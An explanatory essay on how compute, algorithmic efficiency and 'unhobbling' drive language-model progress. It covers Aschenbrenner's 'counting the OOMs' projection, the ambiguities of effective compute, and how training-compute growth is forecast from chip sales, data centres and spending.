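# Compute, algorithms and unhobbling: what limits AI progress, and how predictable each factor is

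## Three sources of progress in AI

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have improved quickly since 2019. Forecasters usually trace this progress to three causes. The first is compute, as developers train models with more computing power. The second is algorithmic efficiency, as researchers find training methods that reach the same result with less computing power. The third is "unhobbling", as developers find ways to get more use out of an existing model, for instance by having it work through a problem in steps before it answers. A common claim is that compute is the easiest of the three to predict and unhobbling the hardest.

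### Making and running a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The network uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to make each prediction. During training, a program feeds text through the network, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Leading models are trained on trillions of tokens.

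Researchers measure the error as loss. The network gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss on a single prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that appeared. If that probability was one half, the loss is about 0.69; if it was one in ten, the loss is about 2.3; if it was one, the loss is zero. The model's loss is the average over a large body of text, and lower is better. Loss measures only how well a model predicts text, so a model can have a low loss and still be little help to somebody with a question.

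This first, general stage is called pretraining. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Pretraining produces a base model, which may respond to a question by answering it or by adding more questions, because lists of questions are also common on the web.

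Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, on human ratings of its answers, or on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. This stage has usually needed less compute than pretraining but a lot of human labour.

Running the finished model also uses compute, called test-time compute, because each token of output requires another pass through the network. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning uses more of it per question than one that answers at once. Developers also build software around the model, called a scaffold, which gives it a memory, tools such as a web browser, and a loop in which to plan and act. Until about the end of 2024, most gains came from larger models, more data and more pretraining. Since then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they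 have come increasingly from post-training and test-time compute.

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Because these numbers are so large, forecasters prefer to count in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, two OOMs are a factor of 100, and half an OOM is a factor of about three (the square root of ten). Multiplying two factors adds their OOMs, so a developer who uses 100 times the compute with a method ten times as efficient is three OOMs ahead.

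### Aschenbrenner's three factors

The word "unhobbling" comes from *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the near future of AI that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner (2024) says he relied on public information, his own ideas and gossip. This affects how reliable his numbers are, because the leading companies don't publish many of the relevant measurements.

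The first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, argues that models might plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. Its method, called "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude), is to estimate how far each factor moved in the four years before GPT-4, extend those trends for four more years, and ask what a second jump of that size would bring.

The three factors can be compared to ways of helping a student do better in a mathematics exam. More compute is like more hours of study. Greater algorithmic efficiency is like a better textbook that gets the student to the same mark in half the hours. Unhobbling is like permission to use scratch paper in the exam, an example that comes from Aschenbrenner. Most people do badly at hard mathematics if they have to give the first answer that comes to mind, and until about 2022 people mostly had language models answer this way. Then "chain-of-thought"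 prompting, which gets a model to write out its steps, came into wide use and made models much better at mathematics.

Aschenbrenner divided algorithmic progress into algorithmic efficiency and unhobbling. An efficiency gain yields a better base model for the same compute, so it can be treated as growth in compute, and "effective compute" combines the two. Unhobbling lets people use abilities that the base model already has, often for a small fraction of the cost of pretraining. The categories sometimes overlap. He listed longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) under unhobbling, but in the same passage described them as effectively a large gain in compute efficiency.

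### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 are successive OpenAI models. The compute figures for them in *Situational Awareness* are estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

| Model | Training compute | Growth over the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP | |
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 3 × 10²³ FLOP | about 2 OOMs |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | about 1.5 to 2 OOMs |

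Aschenbrenner put the total growth in compute at 3,000 to 10,000 times. (The lowest figure in the table gives 2,000; the 3,000 fits the sum of the rounded OOMs.) He regarded the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as unusual, because OpenAI went from a small experiment to using an entire data centre. From GPT-4 onwards, each new model needed a new and much bigger cluster of chips, so growth in compute depends on investment. Better chips alone would have produced far less growth. Moore's law, the long-running trend of improvement in chips, delivered 1 to 1.5 OOMs per decade even in its best days, while the training compute of leading systems had grown by about half an OOM per year for a decade and a half.

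He credited algorithmic efficiency with another 1 to 2 OOMs over the same period, a less certain estimate. A trend of half an OOM per year over four years would give 2. But GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, and OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022, so perhaps only two years' worth of new methods went into the jump, which would give 1. He also noted that OpenAI launched GPT-4 at about GPT-3's launch price, even though GPT-4 was far more capable. This is some evidence of more efficient algorithms, but a method that makes a model cheaper to run does not necessarily make it cheaper to train.

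Compute and algorithmic efficiency together add up to 4.5 to 6 OOMs. Unhobbling adds to this, but *Situational Awareness* describes it only as the step from base model to chatbot and gives no number. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had come closest to measuring it. On METR's set of tasks for AI agents, the GPT-4 base model scored 5%. With the post-training used in OpenAI's first release, the same model scored 20%, and by 2024 better post-training, tools and scaffolding had raised its score to nearly 40%.

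Aschenbrenner illustrated the whole jump by comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, a comparison he admitted was highly imperfect. His argument still relies heavily on it, because the OOMs measure a model's inputs and his conclusion is about its capabilities.

### The projection to 2027

For the four years after GPT-4, up to the end of 2027, he expected a jump of similar size.

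| Factor | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | After GPT-4, to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs, best guess about 2 |
| Effective compute (the two together) | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | from base model to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

*Situational Awareness* projects that effective compute will grow between a thousandfold and a millionfold by 2027, with a best guess of 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or a hundred-thousandfold. That guess is ambitious, because if algorithmic efficiency supplies 2 OOMs, physical compute has to supply the other 3. Aschenbrenner called 2 OOMs of physical compute very likely (a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars) but 3 only plausible (over $100 billion). He illustrated a 5-OOM increase by supposing that GPT-4 took three months to train,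 in which case a leading laboratory in 2027 could train a model of the same level in about a minute.

He used "agent" to mean a system that works alone on a large task for weeks, as a remote colleague might. In 2024 he saw several obstacles to this. A chatbot had no information about the company it was working for, like a clever new hire in the first five minutes of the job. It could not operate a computer as a person does. Its reasoning also went off course after hundreds of tokens, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would equal several months.

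Aschenbrenner suspected that fairly small changes in training could remove this last limit, and he roughly estimated the gain. Jones (2021) had found that, in the board game Hex, about 1.2 OOMs of extra compute during play could replace 1 OOM of training compute. If something similar held for language models, 4 OOMs more test-time compute would have the same effect as about 3 OOMs more pretraining compute, very roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. It is very uncertain whether the Hex result carries over to language models, since Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner.

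### How predictable he thought each factor

A later chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, projects compute from spending already under way. It extends the trend of half an OOM per year into a schedule that starts with the GPT-4 cluster in 2022, at about $500 million. Clusters then grow tenfold every two years until a single one costs over a trillion dollars around 2030. Companies plan such clusters years ahead, so evidence of the plans appears early. The chapter cites, for example, Meta's purchase of 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and Amazon's purchase of a data-centre campus next to a nuclear power plant.

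Unlike compute, algorithmic efficiency cannot be forecast from advance orders. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that individual discoveries seem random, but the long-run trend is "a straight line on a graph". That trend has been observed more than explained. He expected new gains to become harder to find, but he also expected laboratories to make up for this by putting more money and talent into the search. He was less sure about the 2030s, and named algorithmic progress as the hardest input to predict.

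Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" calls unhobbling the "hardest to quantify". That phrase is about measurement, and a factor can be hard to measure without being hard to forecast. The essay's estimates for the years to 2027 show the familiar ranking by predictability more clearly. The range for compute spans 1 order of magnitude, the range for algorithmic efficiency spans 2, and unhobbling has no range.

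Aschenbrenner drew much of this, including the compute estimates, from earlier work, mostly by Epoch AI. He took his trend in algorithmic efficiency from Erdil and Besiroglu, who in 2022 had measured it for image recognition between 2012 and 2021, and from later Epoch AI work that found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. He judged the scale of unhobbling partly from an Epoch AI survey of techniques such as scaffolding and tool use, which typically improved results on many benchmarks by as much as training with 5 to 30 times more compute would.

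### Bottlenecks and the question of data

A bottleneck is the factor whose shortage limits progress at a given time, so adding more of the other factors does little. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner wrote that if machines take over 70% of a job, the remaining 30% soon becomes the bottleneck. He applied the same reasoning to AI research, which needs both researchers and compute for their experiments. A million times more research effort would not make progress a million times faster, because the researchers would be waiting for the same chips.

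Bottlenecks also change over time. *Situational Awareness* argues that by 2024 the main limit on the largest training clusters had shifted from willingness to spend to electric power, because there was little spare capacity and a large new nuclear plant takes a decade to build. A claim that compute is the bottleneck can therefore refer to a shortage of money, chips or power, and these shortages take very different lengths of time to fix.

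Data is a possible fourth factor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists compute, algorithmic advances and data as the three inputs to progress, and newer test-time methods as a further source of improvement. Aschenbrenner did not list data separately, but discussed it as a "data wall" alongside algorithmic efficiency. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on over 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a large archive of the web, held more than 100 trillion tokens in raw form, but fairly simple removal of duplicates reduced this to about 30 trillion. Developers can train on the same text repeatedly, although academic work he cited in *Situational Awareness* found almost no further benefit after 16 passes.

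Aschenbrenner thought scarce data made AI progress more uncertain in both directions. If the laboratories found no way around the shortage, models would plateau despite all the money spent on chips. But a solution, such as having models generate their own practice material and learn from trial and error, might do more than replace the missing text. Most of the web is poor teaching material, and a model trained with GPT-4's compute entirely on excellent material could be much more capable than GPT-4.

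He leaned towards this second outcome, partly because insiders such as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, were optimistic. That is weak evidence, since they had a stake in the answer. His better argument was that a person works through a dense mathematics textbook slowly, trying problems and failing at them, whereas pretraining is more like a very fast skim. Models should therefore be able to learn much more from the same text.

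## Comparing the three in units of training compute

Developers can count compute in FLOP, but a better training method or scaffold has no such natural unit. To compare the three factors, forecasters ask how much extra training compute would have brought the same improvement. Their main terms are "compute-equivalent gain" for a single change and "effective compute" for a whole training run.

### Two definitions and a worked example

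*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines compute-equivalent gain by comparing two training methods. If method A needs compute C to reach a given level of performance and method B needs C/f, then the compute-equivalent gain of B over A is f. For example, if A needs 10²⁴ FLOP and B needs 2 × 10²³, the gain is 5.

The same idea works for changes that developers make after training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, the survey from which Aschenbrenner took his figure of 5 to 30 times, set out four steps:

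1. Train a model with compute C and record its score on a test.
2. Apply the change to a model with the same training compute and record the higher score.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the change would need for that higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The estimates are often only lower bounds because they come from published results rather than new experiments. If a small model with a tool beats a model without the tool that had 20 times the training compute, the result shows only that the tool is equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

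Davidson and colleagues convert improvements into training compute to compare scores that have different units. For example, a gain of ten percentage points on a mathematics test can't be compared directly with a 10% improvement in predicting text. They chose training compute as the "common currency" because earlier research had found a strong relationship between it and the general capabilities of models.

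Gains measured in training compute can look surprisingly large, because performance improves slowly with compute. Part of a model's loss is unavoidable, since no model can predict text perfectly. Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) and found that ten times more compute removed only about a fifth of the avoidable loss. A new method that removes a fifth of the avoidable loss without extra compute therefore has a compute-equivalent gain of about 10.

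Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over an older method. If a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP using a method three times as efficient as last year's, the effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is how much last year's method would have needed for the same result.

Suppose training compute grows 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x a year, both close to common estimates. Effective compute then grows 4 × 3 = 12x a year. That is 1.08 orders of magnitude (OOMs), with 0.60 from compute and 0.48 from efficiency. After four years, effective compute has grown by a factor of 12⁴, or about 20,700 (4.3 OOMs), while physical compute alone has grown by a factor of only 256.

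The idea is older than the current language models. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated that the effective training compute of the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. Physical compute grew by a factor of 300,000 and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 25. To justify multiplying the two, they had to define the capabilities of interest narrowly.

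### A curve that shifts to the left

Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in *The Least Understood Driver of AI* (2026), explains effective compute with a graph. The horizontal axis shows training compute, which increases tenfold with each step, and the vertical axis shows capability. Using one training method at different scales gives a rising line. A better method shifts the line to the left, because every level of capability takes less compute. The size of the shift is the compute-equivalent gain.

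The new line is also higher at any given amount of compute, so a developer can use a better method to match last year's model for less money or to train a better model for the same money. Forecasts of the frontier (the most capable models at a given time) depend on the second use.

All this assumes that the old and new lines are parallel. If they are, the gain is the same at every scale, so a single number describes it. If the new line is steeper, the gain grows with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network. The two definitions above then also give different values, because one compares the methods at the old level of performance and the other at the new, higher level. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates efficiency gains from models' scores on many tests, assumes parallel lines because there was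 too little data to test the assumption in detail.

The choice of performance level matters for the same reason. Hernandez and Brown measured efficiency by the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) argued that using such a low performance level tends to understate progress.

The choice of older method for comparison can matter even more. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large transformers that all use "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but relative to ordinary transformers it stays at a constant factor of 2, with no growth. Readers therefore need to know the baseline to interpret an estimate of effective compute.

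Separate gains also don't always multiply. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from four refinements to the transformer one at a time, and the individual gains multiplied to 3.55. When they removed all four together, they measured a combined gain of only 1.33. They explain that parts of a design suit each other. A modern car with a Model T engine might run worse than the original Model T did, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates what each part contributed. A forecaster who adds up the OOMs from separate papers can overestimate the total in the same way.

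### Cases that fit more than one factor

Better data is usually counted as an efficiency gain. A transformer's training compute is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens, so adding tokens increases compute. Replacing them with the same number of better tokens takes no extra compute, so any improvement looks like the result of a more efficient method. For this reason Ho prefers the term "software progress" to "algorithmic progress", and suspects that most of this progress may come from data.

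Whether an estimate of algorithmic progress includes the gains from better data depends on how it measures performance. Steven Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that better training data hardly helps a model predict a fixed collection of text, though it can help a lot on tests of knowledge and reasoning. An estimate based on loss will therefore leave out most of the benefit, while one based on test scores will include it. Two researchers can disagree about the speed of "algorithmic progress" because one of them is also measuring progress in data.

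Text written by AI models is harder to classify. Byrnes counts it as data, but a commenter on his post argued that it belongs under algorithms because better algorithms produce it, citing AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Both views are reasonable. The choice doesn't affect a forecast of effective compute that includes both data and algorithms, but it matters for predicting whether the next gain will come from researchers' ideas or from paying experts to write training examples.

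Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can make efficiency look far better than it is. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho describes, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT and took 3% of BERT's training compute. That is an efficiency gain of more than 30 times if we count only DistilBERT's own training. But DistilBERT could not have been made without BERT, and training both took 103% of BERT's compute to produce a slightly worse model.

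Estimates of a distilled model's training compute usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, known as the teacher. This is fair if the question is how much compute it takes to make another distilled model once the teacher exists, but it is misleading for the frontier. If the largest model so far took 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation lets developers approach its abilities with less compute, but doesn't give them a way to exceed those abilities with the same 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out distilled models because compute from outside the final training run could distort the link between compute and capability.

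Faster chip software creates a different problem, because forecasters can count it twice. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, and a better kernel keeps the chip busy more of the time. FlashAttention, a well-known example, saves time and energy without changing the number of FLOP. Byrnes imagines a company whose chips run at 60% of their maximum speed during training. When the company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then write better kernels and bring it back to 60%.

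In a sense, the engineers did achieve a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. But suppose the company had doubled its number of chips and now performs twice as many FLOP per day. An outsider who tracks training compute will record that doubling in full. Multiplying by a separate 1.5-fold algorithmic gain would give a total of 3, when the true figure is 2.

Low-precision arithmetic can cause the same mistake. It stores numbers with fewer digits, so a suitable chip can do more operations per second. In Byrnes's example, a company buys chips that support a lower precision, and its staff adapt the training method to work at that precision without much loss of quality. Training becomes 1.3 times cheaper. The staff may count this as an algorithmic gain, while anyone comparing chips will already have counted it as more FLOP per dollar.

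Byrnes suspects that Dario Amodei's 2025 guess that such improvements were worth about a factor of 4 a year includes some of this double counting. The suspicion is plausible because Amodei's examples are in dollars and he includes ways of running a model more efficiently on the hardware. But Byrnes acknowledges that he has never trained a language model, and Amodei has access to measurements that outsiders don't.

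The safest way to avoid the problem is to keep FLOP and dollars separate. Nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, roughly 600 times as much. Byrnes's rough guess is that this 600-fold drop is the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from software that uses the hardware better, 5 from better learning algorithms and 8 from better data. On this estimate, only the algorithms and data reduce the FLOP needed, by a factor of 40. The remaining factor of 15 comes from cheaper FLOP.

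Aschenbrenner and Byrnes classify longer context differently. Aschenbrenner lists it under unhobbling but also calls it an efficiency gain, because a small model with 100,000 tokens of relevant material can beat a much larger model with only 4,000. Byrnes gives it its own category. Early transformers could in principle read very long texts, but this took so much memory that the chips sat almost idle. Researchers removed that obstacle partly by changing the network's design and partly by finding ways to use little extra compute to extend a model trained mostly on short texts. Byrnes thinks these advances are very important but knows of no good way to quantify them. Much of the benefit appears only when someone gives the model a long document, so a test with short questions won't measure it.

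The most important borderline case is reasoning training, in which a model practises long chains of thought on problems with checkable answers. Ho counts it as software progress because it is a new method. But it also uses additional training compute, and the resulting model writes much more before it answers, which raises test-time compute.

Reasoning training added little compute at first. According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, which reports on work by Epoch AI, early reasoning training typically took 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, when the largest training runs took over 10²⁶. At most 1% more compute can't explain much of the improvement, so nearly all of it counted as a gain from the method. But Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* calculated that if the compute used for reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months,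 it would catch up with total training compute in perhaps a year. If a developer uses as much compute for reasoning training as for pretraining, total training compute doubles, and part of the improvement should be attributed to compute.

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that the two stages turn compute into capability at different rates, so their total in FLOP is less informative about a model than it used to be. The Decoder adds that "reasoning training" has no precise definition and that it isn't always clear which steps an estimate includes.

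Models also differ in how much test-time compute they use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from Anthropic, writes about 2 to 3 times as many tokens as its predecessor, and its "extended thinking" setting multiplies that by another 10 to 20. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* finds that versions with a larger token limit tend to have larger compute-equivalent gains. A figure for the gain from reasoning is therefore incomplete without the number of tokens, because letting a model write for longer would otherwise look like a better training method.

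### Where Aschenbrenner drew the line

Aschenbrenner distinguished changes that produce a better base model, which he called "within-paradigm", from unhobbling, which he called "paradigm-expanding" or "application-expanding". He left unhobbling out of his main graph of effective compute.

The line works well for the clearest cases. A better network design improves the base model, while giving the model a web browser leaves the base model unchanged. Reasoning training is harder to classify. It starts from a finished base model, and a small amount may only unlock abilities the model already has, as Aschenbrenner suspected, which would make it unhobbling. But a large amount might also teach the model something new, which is more than unlocking. The commenter on Byrnes's post argued that reasoning training had enabled advanced mathematics and programming that were far out of reach for GPT-4.

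Different definitions can also lead to double counting when forecasters combine sources. Ho's own best guess for software progress includes post-training, and therefore reasoning models, while some older estimates cover only pretraining. A forecaster who adds an allowance for unhobbling to Ho's figure, as Aschenbrenner did with his own estimate, will count reasoning twice.

### Does unhobbling belong on the scale at all?

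In a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Thomas Larsen argued that effective compute is too ambiguous to be useful. An estimate of it depends on the test, the scale and the baseline, and people who use the term often specify none of them. Unhobbling adds to the ambiguity. A scaffold or a step-by-step prompt may help a great deal with practical tasks, but it doesn't improve a model's loss, so its gain on that measure is zero.

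The same change can help some practical tasks far more than others, so an average gain may not describe any of them well. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the training behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions, improved instruction following as much as multiplying training compute by more than 3,900 would. The equivalent figure was more than 130 on some other language tests, and there was no gain on many others.

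Gundlach and colleagues note that the compute-equivalent gain may be undefined if the old method stops improving at some level, since no amount of compute will take it further. For example, a model without web access can't look up this morning's share prices, however long its developers trained it, but with a browser the task may be easy. It would be silly to call this an infinite gain in compute, since the browser hasn't made the model infinitely better at anything else.

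Measuring gains in training compute becomes misleading before the old method stops improving completely. In Larsen's example, an older type of network whose results have almost levelled off might need a million times more compute to match a new method's slightly better result. The new method's measured gain would then be enormous, even if users could barely notice the difference.

These ambiguities have had practical consequences because AI companies put "effective compute" into their safety policies. Larsen quotes an OpenAI policy that called for safety tests whenever effective compute more than doubled but did not define the term. The Anthropic policy he quotes mentioned a measure, loss on a test set, but did not make clear what the baseline was or how to treat changes that leave loss the same. He suggested using scores on a cheap test as the trigger instead. He accepted that companies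 might find scores easier to manipulate than FLOP, though effective compute has the same weakness because it also depends on a test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a study of compute limits in AI regulation, warns that effective compute is harder to measure than training compute and is only as good a guide to risk as the performance measure it is based on.

When a reader asked Larsen about using plain FLOP instead, he replied that after a large algorithmic improvement, two models with the same training FLOP could have very different capabilities. The measure therefore needs some adjustment for better methods, even a rough one.

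Davidson and colleagues offered compute-equivalent gain only as a way to get a rough sense of how much a change matters. They warned that a gain of 5 on one test does not make a change as useful overall as 5 times the training compute, because extra training tends to help with most tasks, whereas many changes made after training help with only a few. They had little confidence in the individual figures but thought them informative as a group.

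This defence is convincing for a narrow comparison. Suppose a company wants a model to do better at mathematics and can either train a larger one or add a system that checks its answers. If larger models still score higher on the same test, the company can reasonably express the checker's benefit as a multiple of training compute. It should also include the extra cost of each answer, which ranged from nothing to about 200 times the original cost in the survey by Davidson and colleagues.

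The defence is much weaker for a forecast of general ability. Aschenbrenner wrote that unhobbling was hard to put on a single scale with compute and algorithmic efficiency, but he still judged its gains to be at least roughly as large as those from either. The tests he cited support large gains in mathematics, programming and work as an agent. They don't justify adding an OOM or two to his projection of effective compute, because that would imply that a better programming scaffold also improves a model's translations.

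## Why the growth of compute can be forecast

Training compute is the product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of a chip × share of that speed achieved × length of the run

The share achieved, called "utilisation", stays well below 100% because chips spend part of a run waiting for data from memory or other chips. Anyone who can find or estimate the four quantities can work out a model's training compute without its developer's help.

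Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, makes a good example. Its name gives its size, 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Rahman, in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the usual number format for training. Suppose Meta achieved 40% of that, a plausible figure for a large run:

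1. At peak speed the cluster could do 16,384 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴, or 1.62 × 10¹⁹, FLOP per second.
2. At 40% utilisation it did 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or 5.6 × 10²³ per day.
3. At six FLOP per weight and token, with about 15 trillion tokens, the run needed 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10²⁵, FLOP.
4. Dividing that total by the daily output gives a run of about 65 days.

At 20% utilisation Meta would have needed 130 days, or twice as many chips.

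### Growth of about five times a year

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOMs a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard dated 5 November 2026. That adds up to roughly a 10,000-fold increase. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x a year. Over four years, the low end compounds to 256-fold growth and the high end to about 1,300-fold. The interval covers only uncertainty about the past rate, not the chance that the rate will change.

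Aschenbrenner extrapolated a slower trend. His half an OOM a year equals about 3.2x.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI split the growth into its physical parts for models from 2018 onwards, whose training compute grew about 4.2x a year.

| Quantity | Growth per year (median) | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x |
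| Peak speed of a chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17x | 3.74x to 4.62x |

The three parts multiply to only about 3.6x, because many models lack a figure for one or more of them. Measured in OOMs, extra chips supplied about 40% of the growth, longer runs a third, and faster chips the rest. Utilisation contributed little, rising by perhaps 1.1x a year among the 22 models with an estimate, which are too few to establish a firm trend. A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* makes a similar point using published figures for large runs, whose utilisation varied by less than a factor of two over six years. Its explanation, which resembles Byrnes's example, is that engineers work mainly to recover the utilisation lost as clusters grow.

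The growth can also be split into higher spending and better chip performance per dollar. According to Epoch AI, the cost of a frontier training run has grown 3.5x a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. Together these give 5.2x a year, close to the measured trend, with spending contributing about three quarters of the growth in OOMs. (Longer runs count as spending here, since the developer pays for the chips for more days.) Performance per dollar has improved unevenly. It was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

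Lengthening training runs can't add to compute growth for much longer. A developer who starts a run today has to use today's chips and methods, while a rival who starts later gets better ones. Suppose a developer has a fixed release date and starts training T years before it. The run gains compute in proportion to T, but its starting technology is worse by a factor of e^(gT), where g is the yearly growth rate of chips and algorithms together. The best length is therefore T = 1/g. If algorithms improve 3x a year and chips 1.35x, the combined improvement is 4.05x, so g is ln(4.05), or about 1.4, and the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

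Epoch AI's more careful version of this calculation gives the same median, with a range of 6 to 14 months. It found that training runs have lengthened by 1.4x a year since 2020. At that rate they would reach the limit in May 2027, give or take about two years. If everything else went on as before, growth in training compute would then fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x. Developers could make up the difference by spending more on chips.

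### Orders, construction sites and a long record

A forecaster can test a trend by projecting it from earlier data and comparing the result with later data. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI started from GPT-3, which was trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and projected training compute forward at 4x and 5x a year to the release dates of two later models.

| Model | Forecast at 4x a year | Forecast at 5x a year | Estimated actual compute |
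|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Gemini Ultra (December 2023) | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

This is impressive but a little circular, because the researchers had taken the 4x to 5x rate from data that included both models. They therefore repeated the forecast using only information available in mid-2020. Depending on which models they counted, the growth rate was then about 3x to 7x, which gives roughly 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. GPT-4's estimated compute still falls inside that range, but the range spans almost an OOM after less than three years.

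The longer record also gives some support for forecasting. The compute used to train notable AI models grew by 4.1x a year from 2010 to May 2024, a total of more than 8 OOMs. But growth among the largest models slowed noticeably around 2018. The same study's tentative explanation is that until then researchers had been running small experiments on chips that were already available, and afterwards they needed large dedicated clusters. The size of the slowdown also depends on whether you include two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

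Forecasters of compute can use more than past trends, because companies have to buy chips, find power and construct buildings, and much of this happens in public. In April 2026 Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). The biggest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, were then expected to make nearly $700 billion of capital investments in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Some of this money goes on leases and power contracts for later years, which are more useful to forecasters than purchases of chips for immediate use.

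A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the very large sites that will operate in 2028 have to be under way in 2026. Epoch AI tracks these sites using satellite images and building permits. The largest it knows of is SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion site will reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

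Analysts also use company accounts, disclosures and press reports to estimate how many chips each maker has sold, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, which Google uses for AI. They had the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024.

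Individual laboratories' spending has grown faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending grew 4x a year, compared with 3x for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company's compute bill would triple to $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

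Nothing similar exists for the other two factors, since no laboratory can order a better training method for 2028.

### When the largest run is not the best model

OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT than for the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern. OpenAI hasn't published the figures, but Epoch AI considered it very likely that GPT-5 used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5 (*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, 2025).

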